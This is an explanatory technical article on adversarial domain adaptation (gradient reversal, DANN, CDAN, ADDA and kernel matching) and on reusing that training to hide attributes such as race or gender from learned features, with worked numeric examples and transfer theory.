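# Adversarial domain adaptation, and why features that transfer can still leak attributes

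## Two goals for features that hide where data came from

Adversarial domain adaptation trains a neural network to still work on data from a new source. During training, a second and usually smaller network learns to predict which source each input came from, using the numbers that the main network computes from that input. The main network adjusts until those predictions fail. Since 2015, researchers have also used this procedure to keep a personal attribute, such as race or gender, out of the numbers that a network computes from somebody's text, photograph or medical record. The equations are nearly the same in both uses, but the requirements for the trained network differ, and it can meet one without meeting the other.

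### A digit classifier and the house numbers

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each pale on a plain dark background. SVHN contains more than 600,000 digits, according to the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, taken from house numbers in Google Street View photographs. These digits vary in colour and typeface, and they often have brickwork behind them or part of a neighbouring digit at the edge. A classifier trained only on MNIST has never had to separate a digit from its surroundings, and it does badly on SVHN even though both datasets use the same ten labels.

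Each collection is a *domain*, a source of data with its own distribution. *Domain shift* is the difference between the distribution a classifier was trained on and the one it is used on. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, used this pair because the gap is wide, and their method failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN. Other shifts look milder. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier trained on film reviews and used on book reviews. In satellite and aerial imaging, according to the survey *Deep Learning Based Domain Adaptation Methods in Remote Sensing* (2025), the shift can come from a change of sensor, ground resolution, landscape or environmental conditions.

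The obvious remedy, labelling some house numbers and training again, costs money, while unlabelled photographs are often plentiful. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* aims to build a classifier with a low error on one domain, the *target*, using only unlabelled examples from it and labelled examples from another domain, the *source*. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target, since the method still needs source labels.

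### Encoder, task classifier and discriminator

Ganin and Lempitsky divide the network into three parts. The *encoder* turns an input into *features*, a vector of numbers. The *task classifier* uses the features to predict the label of interest, here the digit shown in the image. The *discriminator* predicts the domain from the same features.

In their experiments, each training step uses a batch of 128 images, 64 labeled ones from the source and 64 unlabeled ones from the target. The encoder computes a feature vector for every image. The task classifier's error covers only the source images, because only they have digit labels. The discriminator's error covers all 128, because the domain of every image is known. The step then updates the task classifier's weights to reduce the digit error and the discriminator's weights to reduce the domain error. It updates the encoder's weights to lower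 the digit error and *raise* the domain error, usually with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

If this goes well, the encoder stops recording whatever distinguishes a photograph from a scan, and a photographed 7 gets much the same features as a handwritten one. The task classifier can then handle both, even though only the handwritten digits had labels. Engineers can now delete the discriminator. Another network might still be able to tell photographs from scans by their features, but that doesn't matter for reading house numbers as long as the predicted digits are correct.

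### Tweets whose authors should stay hidden

Suppose a network predicts whether the mood of a tweet is positive or negative. Its encoder turns each tweet into features, which a firm stores, sells or uses in decisions about insurance or credit. The firm never asked for the tweet author's race or gender, but vocabulary, spelling and dialect correlate with both, and the encoder can pick up these correlations while it learns to predict mood. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) studied this problem, with sentiment as one of the tasks and race, gender and age as the attributes to hide.

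One reason to hide an attribute such as race is fairness. If the features carry no trace of race, a decision computed from them alone cannot depend on race. This is Elazar and Goldberg's motive, and they point out that leaving the race column out of the data is not enough, because other columns act as proxies for race.

The other goal is to protect privacy from anyone who gets hold of the features. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, describe a phone that sends features to a cloud service in place of the text itself. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, describe a more recent case, a language model that summarises hospital stays and also produces vectors, which a hospital may keep in logs or search indexes. If an analyst who is allowed to read the logs but not the patients' notes can work out a patient's recorded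 race from a vector, the vector leaks information that the access rules on the notes were meant to protect. Liu and colleagues train against this with a gradient reversal layer, the same device that Ganin and Lempitsky used on digits.

### Leakage and guardedness

Under Elazar and Goldberg's definitions, the attribute to hide, z, has *leaked* if someone can train a classifier that predicts it from h(x), the features of an input x, with above-chance accuracy. Otherwise, z is *guarded*.

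Elazar and Goldberg test for leaks with an *attacker*. After the encoder and task classifier have finished training, they freeze the encoder, run the tweets through it and train a new network to predict z from the resulting vectors alone. If this attacker beats chance on examples it wasn't trained on, the attribute has leaked. The attacker can have exactly the same design as the discriminator, as it did in their main experiment. But the attacker trains on fixed vectors, while the discriminator trains on features that change at every step, partly in response to the discriminator itself.

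Under these definitions, one successful attacker proves that an attribute has leaked, but no number of failed attackers can prove that it is guarded, because the next one may be larger or of another kind. Later papers therefore tend to name the classifiers they consider, as any practical claim that an attribute is guarded should. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use *linear guardedness*, which holds when no linear predictor can use the features to do better than a constant guess. They warn that a nonlinear attacker may still succeed. Because one family of attackers may miss what another finds, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports attacks on the same features with neural networks, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method.

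An attacker can also beat chance because the attribute is correlated with the task label. Suppose half the writers in a collection of tweets are women, but men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. An attacker could then predict gender quite well from mood, which the features must contain to be useful, while a blind guess would be right half the time. Elazar and Goldberg avoid this by training and testing the attacker on balanced data, in which mood gives no clue to gender.

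In real records, the attribute to be hidden is usually related to the label. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares features of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but hopes to conceal which patients have a chest tube. The diagnosis alone gives some indication of who has a tube, so they count as leakage only what the features reveal beyond the diagnosis.

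### How the method changed purpose

Soon after the method appeared, Ajakan and colleagues named their network a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) merged the two lines of work. The term *domain confusion*, now commonly used for the state in which a discriminator cannot tell the domains apart, goes back to *Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014). That paper's "domain confusion loss" measured the distance between the domains' average features and used no discriminator.

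Ajakan and colleagues had already noticed that their idea resembled "fair representations", which Richard Zemel and colleagues had proposed in 2013. These are features that do not reveal whether a person belongs to a given group. Ajakan and colleagues noted that the algorithm was different and did not pursue the comparison.

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) credit adversarial domain adaptation as their inspiration and remark that the values of a sensitive variable "can be thought of as different domains". A discriminator that tells men from women does the same job as one that tells photographs from scans. Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to census records, to predict income while hiding gender, and to hospital records, to predict readmission while hiding race. They also trained a network to remove printed text from photographs of faces. The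 paper describes the relationship to domain adaptation as interesting but leaves it for another paper.

Other researchers soon worked on both goals. In the same month, *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), by Christos Louizos and colleagues, applied a single model to fair classification and domain adaptation. In May 2018, Li, Baldwin and Cohn published their privacy paper alongside a companion, *What's in a Domain?*, which used adversarial training to keep text classifiers accurate across domains.

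Work on hiding attributes borrowed domain adaptation's test of success along with its equations, but the test suits that purpose less well. Domain adaptation has no target labels to check against, so Ganin and Lempitsky needed another sign that training had worked. They found that adaptation tended to succeed when the source error was low and the discriminator's error was high, and they suggested watching both when choosing settings. This is a sensible rule of thumb for transfer.

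Li and colleagues then judged privacy in much the same way. They reported how well the discriminator could predict age, gender and location on test data, and treated a low score as better privacy. Elazar and Goldberg objected that no further classifier had checked the features after training. They added that earlier text papers, which used adversarial training to improve transfer or task accuracy, were "less concerned with the ability to recover information" from the features and had not measured it directly. Those papers' goals did not require this measurement. Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*, addressed the objection by requiring the adversary to keep training against the frozen features after the system has finished training.

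### Transfer and concealment compared

| | Transfer | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| What the encoder hides | The domain of an input, such as scan or photograph | An attribute of a person, such as race or gender |
| Who the opponent is | The discriminator, which the developers build themselves | An attacker: anyone who holds the features |
| When the opponent trains | Alongside the encoder, and never again | After the encoder is frozen, for as long as the attacker likes |
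| What data the opponent has | Features of source and target inputs, with the domain of each | The finished features, with the attribute for some of the people; sometimes also task labels or the encoder itself |
| What counts as success | Low error on the target domain | No attacker in a stated class beats chance, and the task classifier still works |
| What a small residue costs | Often nothing; it does harm if the task classifier relies on it and errs on the target | It is a leak, and it may disclose facts about individuals |

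The attacker's knowledge and access vary across settings. In He and colleagues' example, the attacker is a participating hospital that knows from its own records which of its patients had chest tubes. It learns how the features reflect this and uses that to infer the same about other hospitals' patients. Friedrich and colleagues assume that the hospitals also share the encoder, so an attacker could run any sentence through it and build a lookup table from features back to text. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker can't use the encoder, so any leak it finds is a fairly conservative finding.

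The same accuracy can be interpreted as success or failure, depending on the goal. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) reports that a classifier trained on the finished features could tell Amazon product pictures from webcam pictures with only 56% accuracy, and treats this as evidence of domain invariance. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker predicted race from tweet features with 56.0% accuracy, which they treat as a leak. The data and classifiers differ, but each interpretation fits its purpose.

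An accuracy of 56% is barely better than a coin toss for a single tweet, but an attacker can combine many tweets by the same author. With 101 tweets and independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets surely overlap, so the real gain would be smaller, but a weak signal about each tweet can still add up to a fairly strong one about its author.

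Fairness falls somewhere between these cases. If race can be recovered from a credit model's features, it is available to the model's decisions, but they may not use it. Guarded features would rule out that use, which is why Elazar and Goldberg ask for them. A leak creates a risk of unfair treatment but doesn't establish that any has occurred.

The same attribute can fall under both goals. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, use a DANN to predict the age of mice from gene activity. They list sex both among the biological attributes that can spoil transfer between datasets and among the protected attributes relevant to fairness. They conclude that the objectives overlap but have different motivations and need to be examined separately. A developer who hides sex so that a predictor will work on a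 new laboratory's data can stop when the predictions there are good, but one who has promised to keep sex secret must still run an attacker to test whether the features reveal it.

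## How domain-adversarial training works

Developers usually start from the same training procedure whether they want features to transfer or to conceal an attribute. Ganin and colleagues described it for DANN as one objective, three update rules and a gradient reversal layer, and most later variants replace one part of the procedure.

### The objective

Training adjusts three sets of weights: θ_f in the encoder, θ_y in the task classifier and θ_d in the discriminator. Two losses score the result. The task loss L_y is the average of −log p over the labelled source examples, where p is the probability that the task classifier gave to the correct label. It is zero for a classifier that is always certain and right, and it grows without limit as p falls towards zero. The domain loss L_d applies the same formula to the discriminator's prediction of the domain. It is the average over the source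 examples plus the average over the target examples. The objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

Training adjusts the encoder and task classifier to minimize E and the discriminator to maximize it. Because L_d has a minus sign in E, the discriminator maximizes E by minimizing the domain loss, which means learning to predict the domain. The encoder's weights affect both terms, so it can reduce E by making the task easier or by making the domains harder to tell apart. The adversarial weight λ sets how much the domain term counts relative to the task term.

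The goal of training is a *saddle point*, a setting of the weights where no small change to the encoder or task classifier lowers E and no small change to the discriminator raises it. Ordinary training only lowers a loss, whereas DANN updates the encoder and task classifier to lower E while updating the discriminator to raise it.

Ganin and Lempitsky use a network to measure the gap between the domains because the features have many dimensions and their distributions change at every training step, which makes direct measurement hard. The loss of the best possible discriminator can serve as a measure instead, since it is higher when the domains are harder to tell apart. But DANN's discriminator takes only one small step per batch and may be far from its best, so a high domain loss can mean either that the domains have merged or that the discriminator hasn't kept up with the changing features.

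### Three updates and a reversed gradient

For each batch, the program computes the gradient of a loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the other way. With step size μ, the updates are:

- task classifier: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- discriminator: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d
- encoder: θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

The only unusual sign is the minus in front of λ in the encoder's rule. With a plus there, the encoder would learn to make the domains easier for the discriminator to tell apart.

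Standard software lowers one loss for all the weights at once, so it cannot apply the encoder's rule as written. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the discriminator and has no weights of its own. On the forward pass it copies the features, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. No real function does this, because a function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1. Ganin and colleagues call the layer a "pseudo-function" with two incompatible definitions, one for each direction. With the layer in place, ordinary gradient descent on L_y + L_d applies all three rules.

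### One update by hand

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number z, which is 1 for one source example and −1 for one target example. The discriminator uses the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) to compute the probability that an example comes from the source. For the source example, σ(1) is about 0.731, so the loss is −log 0.731, or about 0.313. For the target example, σ(−1) is about 0.269, so the discriminator assigns probability 0.731 to the correct answer, target, and the loss is the same.

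The slope of the source example's loss with respect to z is σ(z) − 1, about −0.269, so raising z would lower the loss. For the target example the slope is σ(z), about +0.269, so lowering z would lower the loss. Ordinary descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the features further apart, to about 1.027 and −1.027. Reversal with λ = 1 flips both slopes, so the same step moves the features closer together, to about 0.973 and −0.973. In a real network, an encoder produces z, and the reversed slope passes back into the encoder and changes its weights, so the features of other inputs move as well.

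The discriminator also takes a step in the same round. Here it has one adjustable weight w, which starts at 1, and its output is σ(wz). Each example contributes a slope of −0.269, and w rises to about 1.054. The output for the source example is now σ(1.054 × 0.973), or about 0.736, so the discriminator is slightly more confident than before, even though the features have moved closer together.

### Batches and the λ schedule

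Splitting each batch evenly between source and target images keeps the domain loss meaningful, because a discriminator that ignores the features is then right only half the time. With nine source images for every target image, it could be right 90% of the time by always predicting "source".

λ is not constant in the image experiments. If p is the fraction of training completed, from 0 to 1, then

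λ_p = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

The weight on the reversed gradient is 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. It is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced this schedule because the gradients from an untrained discriminator are mostly noise. They did not tune the constant 10.

The λ schedule applies only to the encoder. In Ganin and colleagues' formal algorithm, λ also multiplies the discriminator's step, which would keep the discriminator from learning early on. In practice, they fixed the discriminator's λ at 1 so that it trains as fast as the task classifier. The step size also changes, following 0.01/(1 + 10p)^0.75, from 0.01 down to about 0.0017. The encoder's adversarial step depends on the product of λ and the step size, which peaks a little over a fifth of the way through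 training and then falls to about half its peak.

In their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues kept λ constant and had to choose it without any target labels. They used *reverse validation*, which involves holding back a tenth of the data, training a network from source to target, and labelling the target examples with its predictions. They then trained a second network in the opposite direction, with those target examples as the labelled data and the source as the unlabelled domain. They tested this network on the held-back source examples, which have true labels, and chose the settings with the lowest error. This search would have taken too much computation for the deep networks, so they used the schedule instead.

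### The two moons

A small experiment shows what the procedure does to features. Ajakan and colleagues ran it first, and Ganin and colleagues repeated it in the longer paper. The source is 300 points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, and the task is to predict which crescent a point belongs to. The target is another 300 points drawn the same way, rotated by 35° and with the labels removed. The encoder is a single layer of 15 units, and λ is 6.

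The comparison was an ordinary network with the same architecture. Its discriminator also learned from the features, but the discriminator's gradient never reached the encoder. Any difference between the two networks therefore comes from the reversed gradient.

The ordinary network separated the source crescents but misclassified some target points, while DANN classified every point correctly in both domains. A two-dimensional projection of the features helps to explain the difference. In the ordinary network, some target points formed clusters with almost no source points among them, and tips of opposite crescents nearly overlapped. In DANN's features, target points were spread evenly among source points, and the four tips were in four separate corners.

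Each of the encoder's 15 units responds to position relative to a straight line in the plane, so the change is visible in those lines. The ordinary network's lines fell into three groups, which together made a zigzag boundary between the crescents. Most of these lines also roughly captured the angle of rotation, which helped to identify the domain. The ordinary network's two most common lines, which ran parallel from lower left to upper right, disappeared in DANN because they helped to identify the domain as well as separate the source crescents.

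The discriminator in this experiment was a logistic regressor, which can only divide the features with a flat boundary. The experiment shows only that this kind of discriminator could no longer separate the domains, since nobody trained a stronger one on the same features. Making the domains inseparable for a logistic regressor was enough for the classifier to work on the rotated points.

### The size of the discriminator

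A logistic regressor multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid. With 15 features, it has 16 adjustable numbers. For image datasets, Ganin and colleagues used larger discriminators, all with two outputs. When the source was MNIST, they used one hidden layer of 100 units to speed up the experiments. Otherwise they used two hidden layers of 1,024 units. On the Office dataset, which contains photographs of office objects from three sources, the larger network took 256 features as input and had about 1.3 million weights.

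Ganin and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary" and add that tuning them might improve adaptation. Their theory requires only that the discriminator be able to represent whatever the task classifier can. A developer who wants transfer can reasonably pick a discriminator size that trains quickly. When the goal is to conceal an attribute, though, the discriminator's size limits which traces of it the encoder is trained to remove.

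### Why training can fail to settle

In the one-number example, the discriminator can always lower its loss by raising w while the features stay at 1 and −1. If it trained alone until w reached 10, it would give the source example a probability of 0.99995, and the slope that reaches the encoder would shrink from 0.269 to about 0.0005. The encoder would almost stop learning, even though the domains were still as far apart as at the start. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) describe this vanishing gradient in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* as a problem early in training, when the discriminator converges quickly.

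The other failure is endless oscillation. If the features and w keep taking simultaneous steps of size 0.1, with λ = 1 and no task loss, the features approach each other while w grows, and they pass on the 23rd step. The source feature is now slightly negative and the target feature slightly positive, but w is still about 1.8, so the discriminator misclassifies both. Reversal moves the features to increase the domain loss, which is high when the discriminator is wrong, so it keeps driving them apart. Each travels more than 1.2 past zero before w changes sign and the motion repeats in the opposite direction. Each cycle is a little wider than the last. In a real network, the task loss and the shrinking step size restrain this motion but do not guarantee that it stops.

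How often each part takes a step affects both failures. Ajakan and colleagues considered alternating between training the discriminator to convergence and training the rest of the network to convergence. They found that updating all the weights together, using one source and one target example per step, was simpler and worked well. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer* alternates single steps, updating the discriminator with the encoder fixed, then the encoder with the discriminator fixed. Extra discriminator steps make its loss a better measure of how far apart the domains are, but they also make a vanishing gradient more likely.

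### Other losses for the encoder

One remedy is to keep the discriminator's loss unchanged and give the encoder a different one. With *flipped labels*, the encoder minimizes the domain loss computed with source examples labeled "target" and target examples labeled "source". *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* instead trains the encoder to minimize a *confusion loss*, the average of −log q over the domains, where q is the probability that the discriminator gives each domain. For two domains, this loss is smallest when the discriminator gives each a probability of one half.

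In the one-number example with w = 1, all three rules push a source feature down, towards the target's side. The table shows how strongly they push at three positions.

| Rule for the encoder | Push at z = 0 | Push at z = 1 | Push at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| Flipped labels | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Confusion loss | 0 | 0.231 | 0.493 |

At z = 5, the discriminator is almost certain of its answer, so reversal hardly moves the feature, while the other rules still move it. At z = 0, where the domains already coincide, reversal and flipped labels push the feature past zero to the other side. The confusion loss does not push the feature there, and if it replaces reversal in the chase above, the features converge to zero.

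Flipped labels come from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Ganin and Lempitsky tried them as an alternative to gradient reversal, expecting stronger gradients early in training, but saw no significant improvement. Tzeng and colleagues argue that the flipped-label loss works well when one distribution stays fixed and the other moves towards it. If both move, the discriminator can reverse its predictions once the distributions match, which makes training oscillate.

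The method, called ADDA, therefore freezes the source encoder after training it and a task classifier on the labelled source data. A second encoder, for the target data, starts as a copy of the first and is trained against the discriminator with flipped labels. In the one-number example, the source feature stays at 1, and the target feature moves from −1 to about −0.927 in a single step. At test time, target inputs go through the second encoder and then the source-trained task classifier. The discriminator had two hidden layers of 500 units for digits, and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units when the source was colour photographs and the target was depth images.

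Separate encoders can process the two domains differently from the first layer on. Tzeng and colleagues warn that a single network for both domains may be hard to optimise. However, the target encoder has no labels to guide it to the right classes, so it could learn a useless mapping. Starting from the source encoder's weights reduces this risk.

ADDA is poorly suited to hiding attributes because it uses a separate encoder for each domain, so someone has to decide which encoder each input goes through. That choice is obvious for a new laboratory or camera, but if the domains are men and women, it requires knowing the attribute that the features are meant to hide.

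### Bringing the classes into the comparison

DANN's discriminator compares all source features with all target features, without class information. Features for ten digits tend to form ten clusters, and adversarial training may match only some of them. Even if it matches all ten, it can pair clusters from different classes. For example, the target's 7s could land on the source's 1s, and the target's 1s on the source's 7s. If both digits are equally common in both domains, the discriminator can do no better than chance, yet the task classifier mislabels all of those target digits. Because domain confusion does not guarantee that classes match, *Simultaneous Deep Transfer* also uses a few labelled target examples to align them.

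CDAN, the method introduced in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017), uses no target labels. It gives the discriminator the task classifier's predictions along with the features by multiplying every feature by every class probability. For example, features (0.5, 2) and class probabilities (0.9, 0.1) produce 0.45, 1.8, 0.05 and 0.2. When the predictions are certain, averaging these products over many inputs gives a separate feature average for each class, while placing the predictions next to the features would give only one feature average for the whole domain.

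Multiplying each of 256 features by each of 31 class predictions gives the discriminator 7,936 inputs. When there would be more than 4,096, Long and colleagues compress the features and predictions with two fixed random matrices, which approximately preserve the inner products between examples. Because the discriminator's input now includes the task classifier's predictions, the reversed gradient also reaches that classifier. The λ schedule is the same as DANN's, written as (1 − e^(−10p))/(1 + e^(−10p)).

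A wrong prediction could mislead this discriminator, so a variant gives each example a weight of 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. An example with a completely certain prediction gets a weight of 2, and one with a prediction spread evenly over ten classes gets 1.1, so doubtful examples still count for more than half as much as certain ones.

CDAN may not match classes in any deeper sense than DANN. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that the two objectives are equal if the discriminators have unlimited capacity and one task classifier serves both domains. The prediction is computed from the features, so a strong enough discriminator could compute it without being given it. CDAN's advantage must therefore come from the limits of real discriminators and training. CDAN also cannot detect the swap of 1s and 7s, because the target's 7s lie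 where the source has its 1s and so also get the prediction "1".

Researchers have nevertheless applied CDAN to data other than photographs. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings from different devices and uses a fixed random layer to shrink the discriminator's input. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) combines it with a gradient reversal layer and the entropy weights, because matching the features alone may not be enough when their distribution has several clusters.

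### Two task classifiers in place of a discriminator

Saito et al. (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object to domain discriminators for two reasons. A discriminator ignores the boundaries between classes, so the encoder may place target features close to a boundary, where the task classifier is prone to errors. Matching the two distributions completely is also hard, because each domain has its own characteristics.

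Some methods use two task classifiers that start from different random weights. Both learn the source labels, so they agree on inputs that resemble the source, but they may disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The *discrepancy* measures this disagreement as the average absolute difference between their class probabilities. If one gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.4, 0.6), the discrepancy is 0.5.

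Training repeats three steps:

1. The encoder and both classifiers learn to predict the source labels.
2. The encoder stays fixed, and the classifiers change so as to disagree as much as possible on target examples while still predicting the source labels. When Saito and colleagues left out the source labels here, performance dropped sharply.
3. The classifiers stay fixed, and the encoder changes so that they agree on the target examples. The encoder may repeat this step several times on one batch.

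The target features end up in regions where both classifiers learned from source data to make the same prediction. This is a weaker requirement than DANN's, because the target features need not fill those regions in the same proportions as the source features.

### Matching averages with a kernel

Other methods use no adversary. *Kernel mean matching*, in its original form, reweights the source examples and leaves the features unchanged. In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer study in which most of the women are older and have attended a recent screening. Each woman from an underrepresented group should then count for more. The method uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two examples and implicitly places every example in a much larger space. It chooses weights that bring the weighted average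 of the source examples in that space as close as possible to the average of the target examples. It assumes that the link between inputs and labels is the same in both domains. Huang and colleagues warn that the method needs a very large sample if the domains are very different.

Deep networks can instead keep the weights equal and train the encoder to bring the averages together. *Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng and colleagues) does this with plain averages, and also uses the distance between them to decide which layer to adapt and how wide to make it. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) uses a mixture of kernels and adapts three layers at once. Its measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, adds the average similarity within the source to that within the target, then subtracts twice the average similarity between source and target.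 For a single source feature at 1 and a single target feature at −1, with the kernel e^(−(a−b)²/2), this is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135, or about 1.73. It falls to zero when the features coincide.

With a suitable kernel, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. The training loss includes this discrepancy as a weighted penalty, and every part of the network is trained to reduce that loss, so there is no adversarial objective. Comparing all pairs of examples would be slow, so Long and colleagues estimate the discrepancy from groups of four examples, which takes time proportional to the number of examples. The mixture of kernels can be tuned, but unlike a discriminator, it cannot learn to detect new kinds of difference.

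Chadha and Andreopoulos (2018) combine the two approaches in *Improved Techniques for Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*. They add losses based on the maximum mean discrepancy and on reconstruction to the ADDA framework, to align the target encoder's outputs with those of the frozen source encoder.

### Dropping the discriminator in 2026

Researchers still complain that the discriminator is unstable. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification*, left it out of a system that detects emotions and Parkinson's disease in speech. They argue that separate discriminators are hard to train, that their gradients vanish once the domains are easy to tell apart, and that the results depend on λ and on the relative capacities of the encoder and discriminator. Speech datasets make these problems worse because they are often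 small and very varied.

They adapted DALN, an existing image method in which the task classifier also acts as the opponent. The classifier's predictions for a batch of inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per class. The table's *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values, is large when the predictions are both confident and varied. With two inputs and two classes, the norm is 2 if the classifier confidently assigns the inputs to different classes, about 1.41 if it confidently assigns both to the same class, and 1 if it gives every class a probability of one half.

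The adversarial loss is the source table's norm minus the target table's, divided by the number of inputs per domain. A large value means that the classifier's predictions are less confident or less varied on the target than on the source. The classifier is trained to increase this difference while it learns the source labels, and the encoder is trained to reduce it. A gradient reversal layer between them works as it does in DANN. The method still has an adversarial weight, λ, and still phases in the adversarial loss gradually. Kaloga and Kodrasi tried four values of λ, although their early tests suggested that the choice had little effect.

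In their comparison, this method scored higher on average than DANN and CDAN in all four settings, though DANN or CDAN did better on some individual pairs of datasets. The method would be a weak tool for concealing attributes, as would the two-classifier method of Saito and colleagues, because both evaluate the features only through the outputs of task classifiers. An encoder could record the speaker's language or the recording room in some direction that doesn't affect those classifiers' outputs, and neither loss would penalize it.

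## Theory of transfer: when matching the domains helps

A difference between two domains does not harm transfer if no task classifier can respond to it, even if another network could detect it. The standard theory of domain adaptation makes this precise and gives the condition on the discriminator's size. It also includes a quantity that nobody can measure without target labels, and most later criticism concerns that quantity.

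### Measuring the gap with a classifier

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start with tasks that have two labels, 0 and 1, and a class H of classifiers, for example all those that divide the features with a flat boundary. The *H-divergence* between a source S and a target T is

d_H(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1)|

The maximum is taken over all classifiers h in H, and P_S(h = 1) is the share of source inputs for which h outputs 1. Suppose the classifier in H that best separates the domains outputs 1 for 80% of scans and 30% of photographs. The divergence is then 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1. It is 0 when every classifier in H outputs 1 equally often on both domains, and 2 when some classifier in H separates them completely. Some later papers leave out the factor of 2, so their values are half as large.

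Finding this maximum amounts to training a discriminator. In the example, a discriminator that guesses "scan" whenever h outputs 1 is wrong on 20% of scans and 30% of photographs, or 25% overall if both are equally common. If ε is the error of the best discriminator in H on equal numbers of source and target examples, the divergence is 2(1 − 2ε), which is again 1 in the example. The formula requires H to contain the opposite of each of its classifiers, as the class of classifiers with flat boundaries does.

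For most useful classes of discriminators, finding the best one exactly would take far too much computation. Researchers instead train one as well as they can, measure its error ε on held-out examples, and call 2(1 − 2ε) the *proxy A-distance*. A discriminator that is wrong half the time gives 0, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gives 1.6. The proxy can be too low if the discriminator is poorly trained.

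### The Ben-David bound

A small example shows why the bound on target error uses a richer class than H. Let each feature be a single number and H contain all thresholds, in either direction. Half the source examples lie at −1 and have label 0, the other half lie at +1 and have label 1, and every target example lies at 0. Thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 both classify the source perfectly but give opposite labels to the whole target. The H-divergence is only 1, because a threshold can separate the target from just half of the source. However, the region between −0.5 and 0.5, where the two thresholds disagree, separates the domains completely.

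The class HΔH contains all such regions. For every pair of classifiers in H, it has a member that outputs 1 exactly where the pair disagrees. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every classifier h in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + β

Here err_S(h) is the source error, the share of source inputs that h gets wrong, and it can be estimated from labelled source data. Half the HΔH-divergence is the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of classifiers in H disagrees, and it can be estimated from unlabelled data from both domains. The joint error β is the smallest err_S + err_T that a single classifier in H can reach, and estimating it would take target labels.

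To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches β. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so that rate is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the result.

With a source error of 0.05, a divergence of 0.2 and a joint error of 0.04, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.19, since the bound uses half the divergence. With a divergence of 1.6, that half is already 0.8, and the bound is nearly useless. In the threshold example, the source and joint errors are 0 and half the divergence is 1, so the bound is 1. One of the two thresholds does get every target example wrong if those examples all share a label.

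Estimating the divergence from samples adds a correction to the bound. For linear classifiers on 256 features, with 10,000 unlabelled examples per domain and 95% confidence, this correction is about 2.9 under the formula of Ben-David and colleagues. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound cannot certify a particular network, though it is still a guide to what training should aim for.

Four years earlier, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published a first version of the bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* and measured its terms on a language task. They compared three sets of features for adapting a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, from financial news to biomedical abstracts.

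| Features | Training loss on the source | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about 3 million yes/no features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning, 200 numbers | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

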